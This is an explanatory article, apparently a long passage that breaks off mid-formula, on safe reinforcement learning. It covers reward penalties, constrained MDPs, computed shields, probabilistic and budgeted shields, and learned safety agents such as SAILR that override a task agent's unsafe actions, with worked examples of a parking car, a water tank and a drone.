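# Safe reinforcement learning with a separate safety agent that overrides the task agent

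## How a safety agent shares control with a task agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and comes to favour the actions that earned more. On a factory floor or a road, a bad action can injure someone. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning try to prevent such errors, both while the agent learns and afterwards.

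In one approach, a task agent learns to earn the reward while a safety agent checks each action it proposes. The safety agent can override an action, which means replacing it with another before the task agent carries it out. The safety agent may be a computed table, a person or a second learner.

### Trial and error beside a wall

Suppose a car has to learn to park in a bay at the end of a lane, against a wall. Its *state* is the number of free cells of road between its bumper and the wall, together with its speed in cells per time step. Its three *actions* are to accelerate, hold its speed or brake, which change the speed by +1, 0 or −1 before the car rolls forward at the new speed. The *reward* is 10 for stopping in the bay with no free cells left, and −1 for every time step on the way. A *policy* is the rule, possibly a random one, that picks an action in each state. The states, actions,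 rewards and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning.

Because the big reward comes late, the learner needs a measure of how good an action is in the long run. The Q-value, or action-value function, supplies it. For a policy $\pi$, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as

$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big],$$

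the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less: with $\gamma=0.9$, ten points that lie five steps ahead count as about 5.9. A learner with the right Q-values for the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest one. It starts without them and has to estimate them from what happens on the road. That requires *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results the learner does not yet know, and accelerating towards the wall is one of those.

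Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the safe exploration problem. They grant that it hardly matters while all training takes place in a simulator, but they expected training to move into the real world because people are difficult to simulate. An agent with no prior information will probably break its constraints while it explores, according to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025). *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) still lists significant violations during training as a failing of many methods, especially in unfamiliar states. Violations can continue even after an agent learns the task. In a grid world with lava tiles, described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a safety agent reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations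 throughout training. It therefore makes sense to count training violations, meaning all those that occur while the task agent is still learning, separately from the violations of the finished policy.

### Penalise, constrain or block

The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts safety methods into three groups: changing the reward, constraining a separate cost signal, and blocking unsafe actions as they come up.

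Changing the reward is the easiest method to set up. The designer penalises the car for each collision and lets it learn as before. This works only if the penalty is the right size. Suppose the road is sometimes slippery, and braking late saves three time steps, worth 3 points, but crashes the car into the wall once in 25 trips. With a penalty of 50, a crash loses 60 points (the penalty and the missed parking reward), an average of 2.4 per trip, so the car still scores higher by braking late. With a penalty of 100, the average loss is 4.4, and the car scores higher by driving carefully. The designer seldom knows these figures in advance, and Ray and colleagues object that there is no way to convert a safety requirement into the right penalty before training starts. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a penalty can leave the agent unable to learn anything. *Safety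 Representations for Safer Policy Learning* describes an overly cautious agent without safety information that soon settled into moving back and forth between two states, avoiding failure but never reaching the goal.

The second remedy takes harm out of the reward and gives it a signal of its own, the cost. For the car, $c_t$ is 1 when it hits the wall and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process then asks for

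$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost budget. If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost and its own limit. The designer now states an acceptable amount of harm and leaves the trade-off to the algorithm, which is a real gain over guessing at fines.

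However, the constraint applies to an average, so a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred meets a budget of 0.01. Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants, among them a limit on the probability of a high total, a limit on the average over the worst cases, and a separate limit for every state. The scale of the budget also needs care because many tasks set it as an undiscounted sum over an episode, as *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 on each of 1,000 steps has an undiscounted total of 1,000, which is ten times a limit of 100, but with $\gamma=0.99$ its discounted total is just under 100 and meets the limit.

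Both remedies normally have to learn from harm that has already happened. Q-learning, for example, keeps one estimate for each state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Suppose all estimates start at zero, and the car is doing 4 with 6 free cells ahead and holds its speed. It is then still doing 4 with only 2 free cells ahead, and it will hit the wall whatever it does, because even braking carries it 3 cells. The crash lowers the estimate only for the action the car took in that last state. The estimates for the other two actions remain at zero, so the state's value does too. The car must crash from there three times, once with each action, before any of the penalty can reach the estimate for holding speed, which was the mistake. Neural networks generalise across similar states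 and may need fewer crashes, but without outside information they too can learn only from crashes.

Constrained learning usually penalizes unsafe behavior and adjusts the penalty during training. In the version sketched in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the penalty until the car meets it. A common rule is $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat J_c-d))$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty, $\hat J_c$ is the collision rate measured over the latest batch of trips, $d$ is the acceptable rate and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty therefore rises only after collisions have pushed the measured rate above $d$.

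There are partial exceptions. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from a policy that already meets the budget and restrict how far each update can move it. They prove that an update can overshoot the budget, in expectation, by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted size of the update, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose a single action. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is about 1,400, so the worst-case guarantee is weak, although the real overshoot may be far smaller. The bound also applies only to expected cost, so individual crashes can still occur.

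Blocking unsafe actions prevents the crash directly, and it fits a stricter definition of safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a formal safety requirement throughout learning and execution. They observe that an agent can avoid every undesirable state during exploration only if it draws on information from outside its own trials. For a car, someone has to supply a model of the brakes, supervise the car, or provide data from earlier driving, which may itself have included collisions.

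### One time step under an override

Suppose that the car is doing 4 with 10 free cells ahead.

1. The task agent proposes an action. It has not yet learned much about walls, and it proposes to accelerate.
2. The safety agent checks the proposal. At speed 5 the car would have 5 free cells left, and it needs 10 to stop (4, then 3, 2 and 1). The proposal fails.
3. The safety agent substitutes another action. Holding speed leaves 6 free cells, exactly the distance the car needs to stop from speed 4, so the safety agent chooses that.
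4. The car executes the replacement and rolls forward 4 cells. The environment returns the new state and a reward of −1.
5. The task agent updates its estimates and proposes its next action. From here on only braking passes the check, and four brakes bring the car to rest in the bay.

The safety agent has to keep the car out of every state from which a crash is unavoidable. In this example, the proposed action would not have caused a collision on that step, or even on the next one if the car had braked. A safety agent that looked only one step ahead would have allowed it and then had no safe actions left. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal is visible.

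The safety agent should also leave safe actions unchanged. If it always braked, it would prevent every collision but also stop the task agent from learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes this condition. If $\nabla(s)$ is the set of actions allowed in state $s$, the executed action equals the proposed one whenever the proposed one is in $\nabla(s)$. The safety agent can also give the task agent this set in advance, so that the task agent never proposes an unsafe action. A safety agent computed from a model is called a shield. It is a pre-shield if it restricts the task agent's choice beforehand and a post-shield if it corrects the choice afterwards.

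Designs differ in who detects danger, who chooses the replacement action, and what the task agent learns about the intervention. These decisions are largely independent. For instance, a person can detect the danger and press a button that triggers a programmed brake.

Detection can rely on a calculation, human judgement or a safety critic, which is a learned estimate of the future violations an action will cause. The replacement action can come from a simple backup policy such as "brake", a recovery policy that has learned to get out of danger, or the task agent's own ranking of actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses Q-learning, which makes the best admissible action easy to identify. The choice of replacement affects performance even when every candidate is safe. In the example above, the car parks in five steps if the safety agent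 chooses "hold" and needs at least six if it chooses "brake".

When the safety agent overrides an action, a design can hide the override from the task agent, report the executed action to it, or add a penalty. If the design hides the override and the safety agent replaces "accelerate" with "hold", the task agent may credit "accelerate" with the result of "hold". *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends tying the reward to the executed action.

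### Three families and their origins

Safety agents come in three families. Computed shields derive the permitted actions from a model of the environment and a formal statement of what must never happen. In the veto family, a person, or a program trained on that person's decisions, watches the task agent and blocks actions that look dangerous. Learned supervisors estimate from experience which actions lead to harm, and step in or take control based on that estimate. These families overlap; Alshiekh and colleagues, for example, compare a shield to the human teachers in earlier research, except that a shield gives advice only when safety requires it.

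The idea of a separate component that can forbid actions long predates its use in reinforcement learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems that move from event to event and asked when a supervisor can keep such a system within a set of legal sequences of events. Their 1989 paper, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, sets out the theory with examples. A supervisor can disable some events, such as the start of a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. It can therefore enforce such a set only if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. If the legal set fails this test, it has a unique largest subset that passes, and a supervisor that enforces this subset restricts the system as little as possible.

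One illustration uses a cat and a mouse in a five-room maze, with one cat door that nobody can close. The least restrictive solution lets either animal leave its starting room, but once one has left, the supervisor shuts the other in. In the car example, a skid is like the cat going through that door, because the supervisor cannot block it.

Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor only forbids actions, much as a pre-shield does. The practice of correcting a decision after it is made comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues wanted to guarantee a few critical properties of circuits too complex to verify as a whole. One of their examples is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may contain elaborate code for handling traffic flow and weather, but it must never show green to both roads, and it must show red to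 both when an emergency vehicle approaches. They attach a small shield to the controller's output, and the shield changes the lights only when that output would break a rule. Keeping both lights permanently red would also satisfy these rules, but it would discard everything useful the controller does. Earlier enforcement methods could halt a faulty program or delay its actions until they proved safe. A traffic light must always show something, so the shield has to correct the output immediately, without knowing what comes next.

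A learning car also cannot stop time while a safety agent decides what to do. When Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the shield to reinforcement learning, they had to add an abstraction, a simplified model that allows for everything the real environment can do that matters for safety. The traffic-light shield did not need one because its rules concern the controller's own inputs and outputs, whereas "never hit the wall" depends on how the car responds to its brakes.

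## Proofs for shields computed from a known model

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield from the safety requirement and the abstraction before the task agent takes its first action. The shield comes with a proof that no violation can occur, during or after training, as long as the abstraction includes everything the real environment does. Much of the later theory deals with cases where no such abstraction is available or where every action carries some risk.

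### Building a shield for a water tank

The running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The task agent opens and closes the inflow valve and must learn to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in an unknown way. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second in either case. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

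Building the shield takes five steps.

1. *Turn the requirement into an automaton.* This is a simple machine that reads actions and observations one at a time and enters an error state as soon as they break the requirement. The tank's automaton has to remember the valve's setting and how long it has lasted, because closing the valve is legal after three seconds and illegal after one.
2. *Write the abstraction as a second automaton.* It tracks what the water can do. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second, and with the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1. The heater does not appear in it, and neither do any probabilities.
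3. *Combine the two into a game.* Each state of the game pairs a state of one automaton with a state of the other. The task agent picks an action, and the environment answers with any outcome that the abstraction allows. The task agent loses if the requirement's automaton ever reaches its error state. The tank's game has 602 states, which fits six phases of the valve times 100 water levels, plus one state for a lost game and one for a game already won.
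4. *Work backwards from the lost states.* Start with a set $D$ that holds only the error state. Add every state in which each available action could lead into $D$, and repeat until there is nothing left to add. The states outside $D$ form the winning region $W$.
5. *Read off the shield.* A pre-shield lists the actions whose every possible outcome lies in $W$. A post-shield lets such an action through and replaces any other with one that passes the same test.

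According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the fourth step takes time proportional to the size of the game. It produces the limits on the valve, as an example with an almost empty tank, measured in whole litres, shows. If the tank has 1 litre left and the valve must stay shut for another second, the tank may run empty, because that litre may flow out. A tank with 2 litres left and two seconds to go may also run empty, since a second later it may have 1 litre left and one second to go. Closing the valve at 3 litres can lead straight to that second state, so the shield blocks it. Closing it at 4 litres is safe because the level falls to 1 litre at worst before the task agent can reopen the valve, after which the inflow at least matches the outflow.

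Once the task agent opens the valve, it must stay open for three seconds, and the water level may rise by up to 2 litres each second. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the level reaches 99 at most. At 94, it could reach 100, which the requirement forbids, so the shield blocks the task agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. A valve that has already been open for three seconds may stay open up to 97 litres, because the task agent can close it one second later. A rule based only on the water level could not distinguish these two cases.

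### What the two proofs assume

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation and that it blocks no more than it must.

The proof that no violation occurs is by induction. The tank starts in the winning region, which contains no error state. Every permitted action keeps the tank in that region, whichever outcome follows, and every state in the region has at least one permitted action, so the task agent never gets stuck. The proof does not depend on how the task agent learns or how good it is, so the guarantee holds from the first random action onwards.

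To prove minimal interference, Alshiekh and colleagues suppose that the shield has blocked an action. They construct an environment that agrees with everything observed so far and gives every outcome allowed by the abstraction a positive probability. The blocked action would leave the winning region, so some sequence of outcomes would then lead to a violation whatever the task agent did. A safety violation always shows after finitely many steps, so this sequence is finite and has a positive probability. A shield that permitted the action could not have ruled out a violation in this environment, which it cannot distinguish from the real one.

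Both proofs depend on the abstraction, which can fail by allowing for too little or too much. If the tank springs a leak and loses 2 litres a second, closing the valve at 4 litres can empty it, and the proof no longer applies. The construction also counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the task agent, so the shield only has to work in environments that match its model. Taken literally, this means the shield stops blocking anything once it observes a drop in the water level that the abstraction rules out, and a designer would need an alarm or a backup policy for that case.

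Suppose a cautious designer allows for an outflow of 2 litres from the start. The inflow may be as low as 1 litre, so the tank could drain even with the valve open. The winning region is then empty, and no shield exists. An abstraction must include everything that can happen, but if it also includes too much that cannot happen, it may rule out every shield.

The shield also depends on correct observations. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot make a vision system recognise objects correctly.

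### Why learning still converges, and when the argument lapses

A shield changes the problem the task agent has to solve. Tabular Q-learning provably finds the best policy for a Markov decision process if it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step sizes at a suitable rate, but this guarantee may not hold when the shield keeps replacing its actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues show that shielding preserves convergence by treating the environment and the shield as one larger environment. Each of its states combines a state of the original process with a state of the shield. A pre-shield removes the blocked actions from this environment, while a post-shield leaves them available but gives each the same effect as its replacement. Either way, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process, so every algorithm that converges on such processes also converges here. The argument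 doesn't establish convergence for algorithms that lack a convergence proof, including most that use deep neural networks.

It has two conditions. The task agent must be able to observe the shield's state, such as how long the valve has been open, unless the environment's current state already reveals it. The rule for choosing replacements must also stay constant over time, including its probabilities if it is random.

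For example, suppose an engineer updates the parking car's shield midway through training so that it replaces "accelerate" with "brake" instead of "hold". The estimate for "accelerate" then mixes the results of two different actions, and the learner no longer faces a single process with fixed probabilities. Learning may still succeed, but the argument applies again only once the shield stops changing for good, and only if the task agent keeps exploring.

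Even a fixed shield has to stay on after training, because the task agent converges to the policy that is best with the shield in place. If the learner credits a blocked proposal with the reward of its replacement, an optimal policy can include unsafe proposals, since the shield always replaces them with safe actions. If the learner penalizes blocked proposals instead, it will tend to avoid them, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy is not guaranteed to be free of them.

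### Continuous motion

A real car's position and speed vary continuously, so an algorithm cannot list its states and work backwards through them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to get the same kind of guarantee.

In continuous state spaces, a *control invariant set* takes the place of the winning region. From every state in the set, at least one action keeps the system inside it, whatever disturbance occurs. If the set contains only safe states, the safety agent only needs to check that every state the proposed action could lead to is in the set. The proof is again by induction on time steps.

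The other approach looks ahead from the current state. The safety agent plans a sequence of actions to follow the proposed one, such as braking to a standstill, and computes the *reachable set*, meaning every state the system could occupy during the plan. It accepts the proposal if every state in the set is safe and the plan is sure to end in a state where the system can safely remain, such as a car standing still in an empty lane. If a later proposal fails the check, the system can carry out the rest of the last plan that passed.

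A car with reliable brakes has a simple control invariant set. Let $x$ be its distance to the wall in metres, $v$ its speed and $b$ the deceleration that full braking achieves. The car needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so its safety margin is

$$h = x-\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The states with $h\ge 0$ form a control invariant set, because full braking keeps $h$ constant until the car stops. At 10 metres per second with $b=5$, the car needs 10 metres to stop. A safety agent that checks only for membership in the set would allow any action by the task agent until the margin is nearly gone, and would then brake as hard as possible.

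A *control barrier function* makes the intervention gradual. It is a function such as $h$ that is non-negative exactly on the set to be protected, together with a limit on how fast it may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha h,\qquad \alpha>0.$$

The permitted rate of decrease shrinks with the margin, and at $h=0$ the margin may not fall at all. For the car, the condition limits the acceleration to $b(\alpha h/v-1)$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a speed of 10 metres per second, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate when it is 30 metres from the wall. It must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared at 20 metres, and fully at 10 metres. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) cites two efforts to restrict a learner with such functions.

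These guarantees hold only if the model covers every disturbance and every error in the designer's knowledge of the system. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop from the same speed, so a margin computed with $b=5$ is 15 metres too short. Krasowski and colleagues stress that the model may be much simpler than reality, provided its reachable sets contain everything the real system can do. Other road users make such guarantees difficult, because they can cause collisions that the car cannot avoid. Designers often weaken the requirement so that it rules out only collisions that would be their own system's fault.

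### Hidden states and goals that must be reached

A shield may also have to act without knowing the exact state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues use a shield that tracks the *belief support*, the set of all states that are possible given the actions and observations so far. The shield permits an action only if every belief support that could follow is still winning. In the parking example, a car at speed 4 needs at least 10 free cells to hold its speed safely. If fog makes it uncertain whether the car has 9, 10, 11 or 12, the shield makes it brake, because holding its speed would be fatal if it had 9.

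Carr and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, the set of states to which it gives nonzero probability, and not on the probabilities themselves. The designer therefore needs to know which observations each state can produce and which transitions are possible, but not how likely the transitions are. To guarantee that the system avoids bad states, the model must contain every real transition, but it may also contain some that never happen.

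If the system must also reach a goal, the model has to contain exactly the real transitions, since a transition that exists only in the model might be the only route to the goal. Even then, the shield only blocks dead ends and cannot make the task agent go to the goal. The task agent eventually reaches it if it keeps trying every permitted action, but there is no limit on how long that may take.

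In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) present a post-shield that enforces goals directly, including goals that a robot has to reach repeatedly. The shield counts how often the robot passes up an action that would bring progress, and raises the probability of that action with each missed chance until the robot takes it. The guarantees require the graph of possible transitions but not their probabilities. They also tested the method on a simulated lunar lander, using a grid that assumes each command moves the craft by exactly one cell. The lander's actual dynamics are far more complicated, so the guarantees don't cover this shield, but the lander came down safely on its pad in 87% of 200 runs.

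### Allowing a small risk

Sometimes no policy can rule out a violation. For example, a gust may push a drone into a building whatever the drone does. A game against the environment treats every possible gust as one that will happen. Jansen and colleagues therefore replace the hostile environment with a probabilistic one and ask how likely a violation is.

Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$. The smallest achievable risk of a violation within $h$ steps follows from the risk within $h-1$ steps:

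$$p_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,p_{h-1}(s'),\qquad p_h(s)=\min_a p_h(s,a).$$

The recursion starts from $p_0(s)=0$ for safe states, and $p_h(s)=1$ for every state in $U$. The shield permits an action if $p_h(s,a)\le\varepsilon$, where the designer chooses the threshold $\varepsilon$.

Suppose a drone hovers beside a building. Flying off into the open carries a crash risk of 0.05 and no risk afterwards. Each step of waiting carries a risk of 0.02 and leaves the drone beside the building. Over two steps, waiting twice carries a total risk of about 0.04, so it looks safer than flying off. Over three steps, waiting first carries a total risk of at least 0.059, so flying off is safer. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a shield with a two-step horizon permits both actions, and one with a three-step horizon permits only flying off.

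The horizon must be finite, because any small risk that keeps recurring becomes a certainty over unlimited time. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting it to the length of the mission or the expected battery life. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in the model build up as the horizon grows.

A fixed threshold can leave the task agent with no permitted action. In that case, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* permits the safest action and any others whose risk is within a small margin of it. Jansen and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield permits an action if $\delta\, p(s,a)\le\min_{a'}p(s,a')$, so with $\delta=0.5$ an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, but if its risk is zero, the rule blocks every action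 that carries any risk. They also lower $\delta$ to loosen the shield when the task agent stops making progress and reset it later, so the convergence argument for fixed shields doesn't cover their method.

A probabilistic shield requires a model that gives the probabilities of events, or at least conservative estimates of them, rather than only a list of possible events. Jansen and colleagues learn how other agents behave by observing them in small training arenas, and assume that these agents will behave the same way in larger ones. To keep the calculation manageable, they drop everything from the model that affects only the reward. In one Pac-Man maze, this reduces the model from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$.

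### How permitted risks add up

The check at each step counts only future risk, not the risk already taken. Suppose action B causes a crash with probability 0.1, action A never does, and the designer wants the risk over a four-step trip to stay within 0.1. Before each step, the shield computes the risk of using B now and acting as safely as possible from then on. This is always 0.1, because A carries no risk, so the shield permits B every time. A task agent that uses B once stays within the limit, but one that uses it at all four steps crashes with probability $1-0.9^4$, or about 0.34.

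Jansen and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their shields, warning that a sequence of bad choices may lead to a violation with high probability. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* works through a similar example and accepts the gap because the alternatives also have drawbacks. A shield that forbids B after one use is harder to compute and restricts the task agent because of a danger that has already passed. A shield that never permits B would often block every action in other tasks.

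*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines what a shield with a memory can achieve. Its *optimistic* shield adds up the extra risk the task agent has taken at each step, compared with the safest choice, and weights each amount by the probability of reaching that step. The first use of B adds 0.1. The second would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and bring the total to 0.19, so the shield blocks it.

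Memory closes the gap in this example but not in general. Heck and colleagues prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a task in which no shield can both keep all policies within the limit and leave all safe policies unchanged. Their proof uses a task with five states. For example, suppose a coin toss sends a drone to one of two gates, where it can wait safely or take a shortcut that always ends in a crash. If the risk limit is 0.5, a policy that takes the shortcut at only one of the gates is acceptable, because its risk is exactly 0.5, but a policy that takes it at both gates always crashes. When the drone proposes the shortcut at one gate, the shield cannot determine what the drone would have done at the other. If the shield blocks the shortcut at either gate, it interferes with an acceptable policy, and if it blocks neither, it allows the policy that always crashes.

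The optimistic shield uses the best case for the gate it does not observe, so it permits the shortcut at both gates. A *pessimistic* shield, which uses the worst case, blocks the shortcut at both gates and is safe, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than a shield that accepts no risk.

Heck and colleagues therefore look for safe shields that cannot permit anything more without becoming unsafe. They call these shields *saturated* and prove that one always exists. In the example, a saturated shield could permit the shortcut at the first gate but never at the second. They approach such a shield by adding permitted choices one at a time, from recorded or ongoing runs, and keeping each addition only if the worst policy the shield allows stays within the limit. Safety holds if these additions are made between episodes. A shield that grew mid-episode could permit the shortcut at whichever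 gate the drone had reached, so the drone could crash every time even though each version of the shield was safe.

All these guarantees assume exact knowledge of the transition probabilities. A shield without memory can also leave the failure risk far above the limit. In a power management task with a limit of 0.2, Heck and colleagues found that such a shield left a greedy task agent with a failure risk of 0.479, the same as with no shield.

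### Risk budgets and estimated probabilities

The impossibility proof concerns shields that see only the history and the proposed action. A task agent could also declare in advance how it intends to spend its risk. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build their shield on this idea. The task agent starts with a violation budget $p$, the total probability of a violation that the designer accepts. With each action, it also states how much budget $v(s')$ it wants to have in each possible next state. The shield accepts an action $a$ and its allocation if

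$$\sup_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\ \le\ y,$$

where $y$ is the current budget and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of transition probabilities that the designer considers possible. If the task agent chooses at random among several actions and allocations, the condition applies to their average. Every state must also receive at least the risk that remains there under the safest policy, so a state in which a violation has occurred must receive 1.

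The safety proof follows from these two rules. The expected budget never rises, and the budget equals 1 wherever a violation has happened, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the initial budget $p$.

With a budget of 0.1, using action B once requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × $v$ ≤ 0.1. So $v$ must be 0, which leaves no budget for the remaining steps, and B is no longer available. At the two gates, the drone has to divide its budget before the coin lands. It can reserve the whole budget for either the first gate or the second, and the shield then permits the shortcut only at that gate. The shield therefore allows either of the acceptable policies but never the one that crashes at both gates.

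*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proved that, when the probabilities are known exactly, a shield can make every policy it allows safe, as long as the policy depends only on the current state and its safety level. It also proved that the best of these policies comes close to the best safe policy overall. For learners that have no model, *ProSh* (2025) gives each state a budget similar to the safety level, measured in expected discounted cost, but its conditions on the budget hold only approximately.

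Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the theory to probabilities estimated from data. They place an interval around each estimate and compute the shield for the worst combination of values within the intervals. If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, every policy that the shield allows respects the limit in the real environment. Because the intervals are statistical, this holds only at a chosen confidence level, which is 95% in their experiments. As data accumulate, the intervals shrink and the shield becomes less restrictive.

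Their formula for the intervals shows how much data this takes. If an action has caused no crash in $n$ trials, the upper end of the interval for its crash risk is $1-(\tau/2)^{1/n}$, where $\tau$ is the accepted probability that the interval is wrong. With $\tau=0.05$, the upper end falls below 0.1 after 36 trials without a crash. But all the intervals have to be right at once. In a model with 1,000 possible transitions, each interval gets a thousandth of the 0.05, so that one action in that one state needs 101 trials without a crash.

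Data alone cannot prove that an event is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has a known minimum probability. Under the second assumption, enough samples make it very unlikely that a possible transition is missing from the data. When they used the raw estimates without intervals, the shield often broke the safety limit on small and medium samples. When they used intervals but had too few samples, they sometimes could not construct a shield.

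They collected their samples in a simulator, trying every action in every state, so the guarantee does not cover data collection. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead gathers data while the task agent trains, starting from a known graph of possible transitions, and recomputes the shield as the estimates improve. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A shield that uses the upper bound blocks the action, so the task agent never tries it and the interval never narrows, while a shield that uses the lower bound permits it, although the true risk may be 30%. In either case, the shield does not track past risk, so permitted risks can still add up over an episode. The shield also changes during training, so the convergence proof for fixed shields does not apply.

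## Proofs for safety agents that learn when to intervene

Most of the shields described so far need a model of the possible transitions or a simulator that can run every action in every state. Two theories replace the model or simulator with estimates of future harm, which a safety agent can learn from experience.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, in which the safety agent compares each proposed action with what a backup policy would do. Its guarantee holds while the task agent is still learning, but it requires a good backup policy. *DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023; first appeared in 2021) treats the two agents as players in a game. The safety agent learns both when to override and which action to substitute, and receives a penalty for each override. DESTA requires no backup policy, but its theorems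 assume that the task agent has stopped changing.

### Comparing a proposal with the backup policy

SAILR's safety agent has a backup policy $\mu$ and a safety critic $\bar Q$. The critic's value $\bar Q(s,a)$ estimates the risk of a violation if the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the backup policy from then on. $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ is the risk if the backup policy also chooses the current action. The safety agent overrides the proposal, and executes the backup policy's action, if

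$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta,$$

where the designer chooses the threshold $\eta$.

Suppose the backup policy is to brake and $\eta$ is 0.05. On a damp road, braking carries a risk of 0.02, holding speed 0.03 and accelerating 0.30. The safety agent lets the car hold its speed, which adds only 0.01 to the risk, but overrides a proposal to accelerate, which adds 0.28. On sheet ice, all three actions carry a risk of about 0.6, so the safety agent allows any of them, because braking is no safer. A rule that blocked every action with a risk above 0.1 would override all three and brake instead. Several learned supervisors, including Recovery RL, apply this kind of limit directly to the critic's estimate, and Wagener and colleagues argue that it can be too conservative.

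The theory assumes that the designer can recognise an unsafe state and that entering one ends the run. Entering an unsafe state has a cost of 1, and "risk" means the expected discounted cost. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as a crash at the start, so SAILR's bounds barely constrain crashes late in a long run.

### The guarantee while the task agent learns

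Suppose first that the critic is exact and $\eta$ is zero. The safety agent then permits an action only if it is no riskier than the backup policy's choice. The risk of the whole run equals the backup policy's risk from the starting state plus the expected discounted sum of the differences $\bar Q(s_t,a_t)-\bar Q(s_t,\mu)$ for the executed actions. Each difference is at most zero on average, so the run is at least as safe as following the backup policy throughout. This holds for any task agent, including an untrained one that acts at random.

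It also shows that the backup policy only has to be safe from the starting state and doesn't have to earn any reward. For example, brakes that can stop a car at 50 kilometres per hour but not at 150 are good enough if the car starts from rest. Accelerating to a speed at which the brakes fail would be riskier than braking, so the safety agent would block it.

A learned critic makes errors, and the theory measures them by how far its estimates disagree from one step to the next. Wagener and colleagues call an override rule $\sigma$-admissible if all estimates lie between 0 and $\gamma$ and, for every action in every safe state,

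$$\bar Q(s,a)+\sigma\ \ge\ c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\bar Q(s',\mu)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the immediate cost plus the critic's average estimate one step later. If the critic's risk estimate for an action is 0.05, but its estimates in the next states average 0.07, the shortfall is about 0.02, and $\sigma$ must be at least that large. An exact critic has $\sigma=0$, and a suitably cautious critic can also have $\sigma=0$.

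For any task policy, the risk under the override, $\bar V^{\pi'}$, then satisfies

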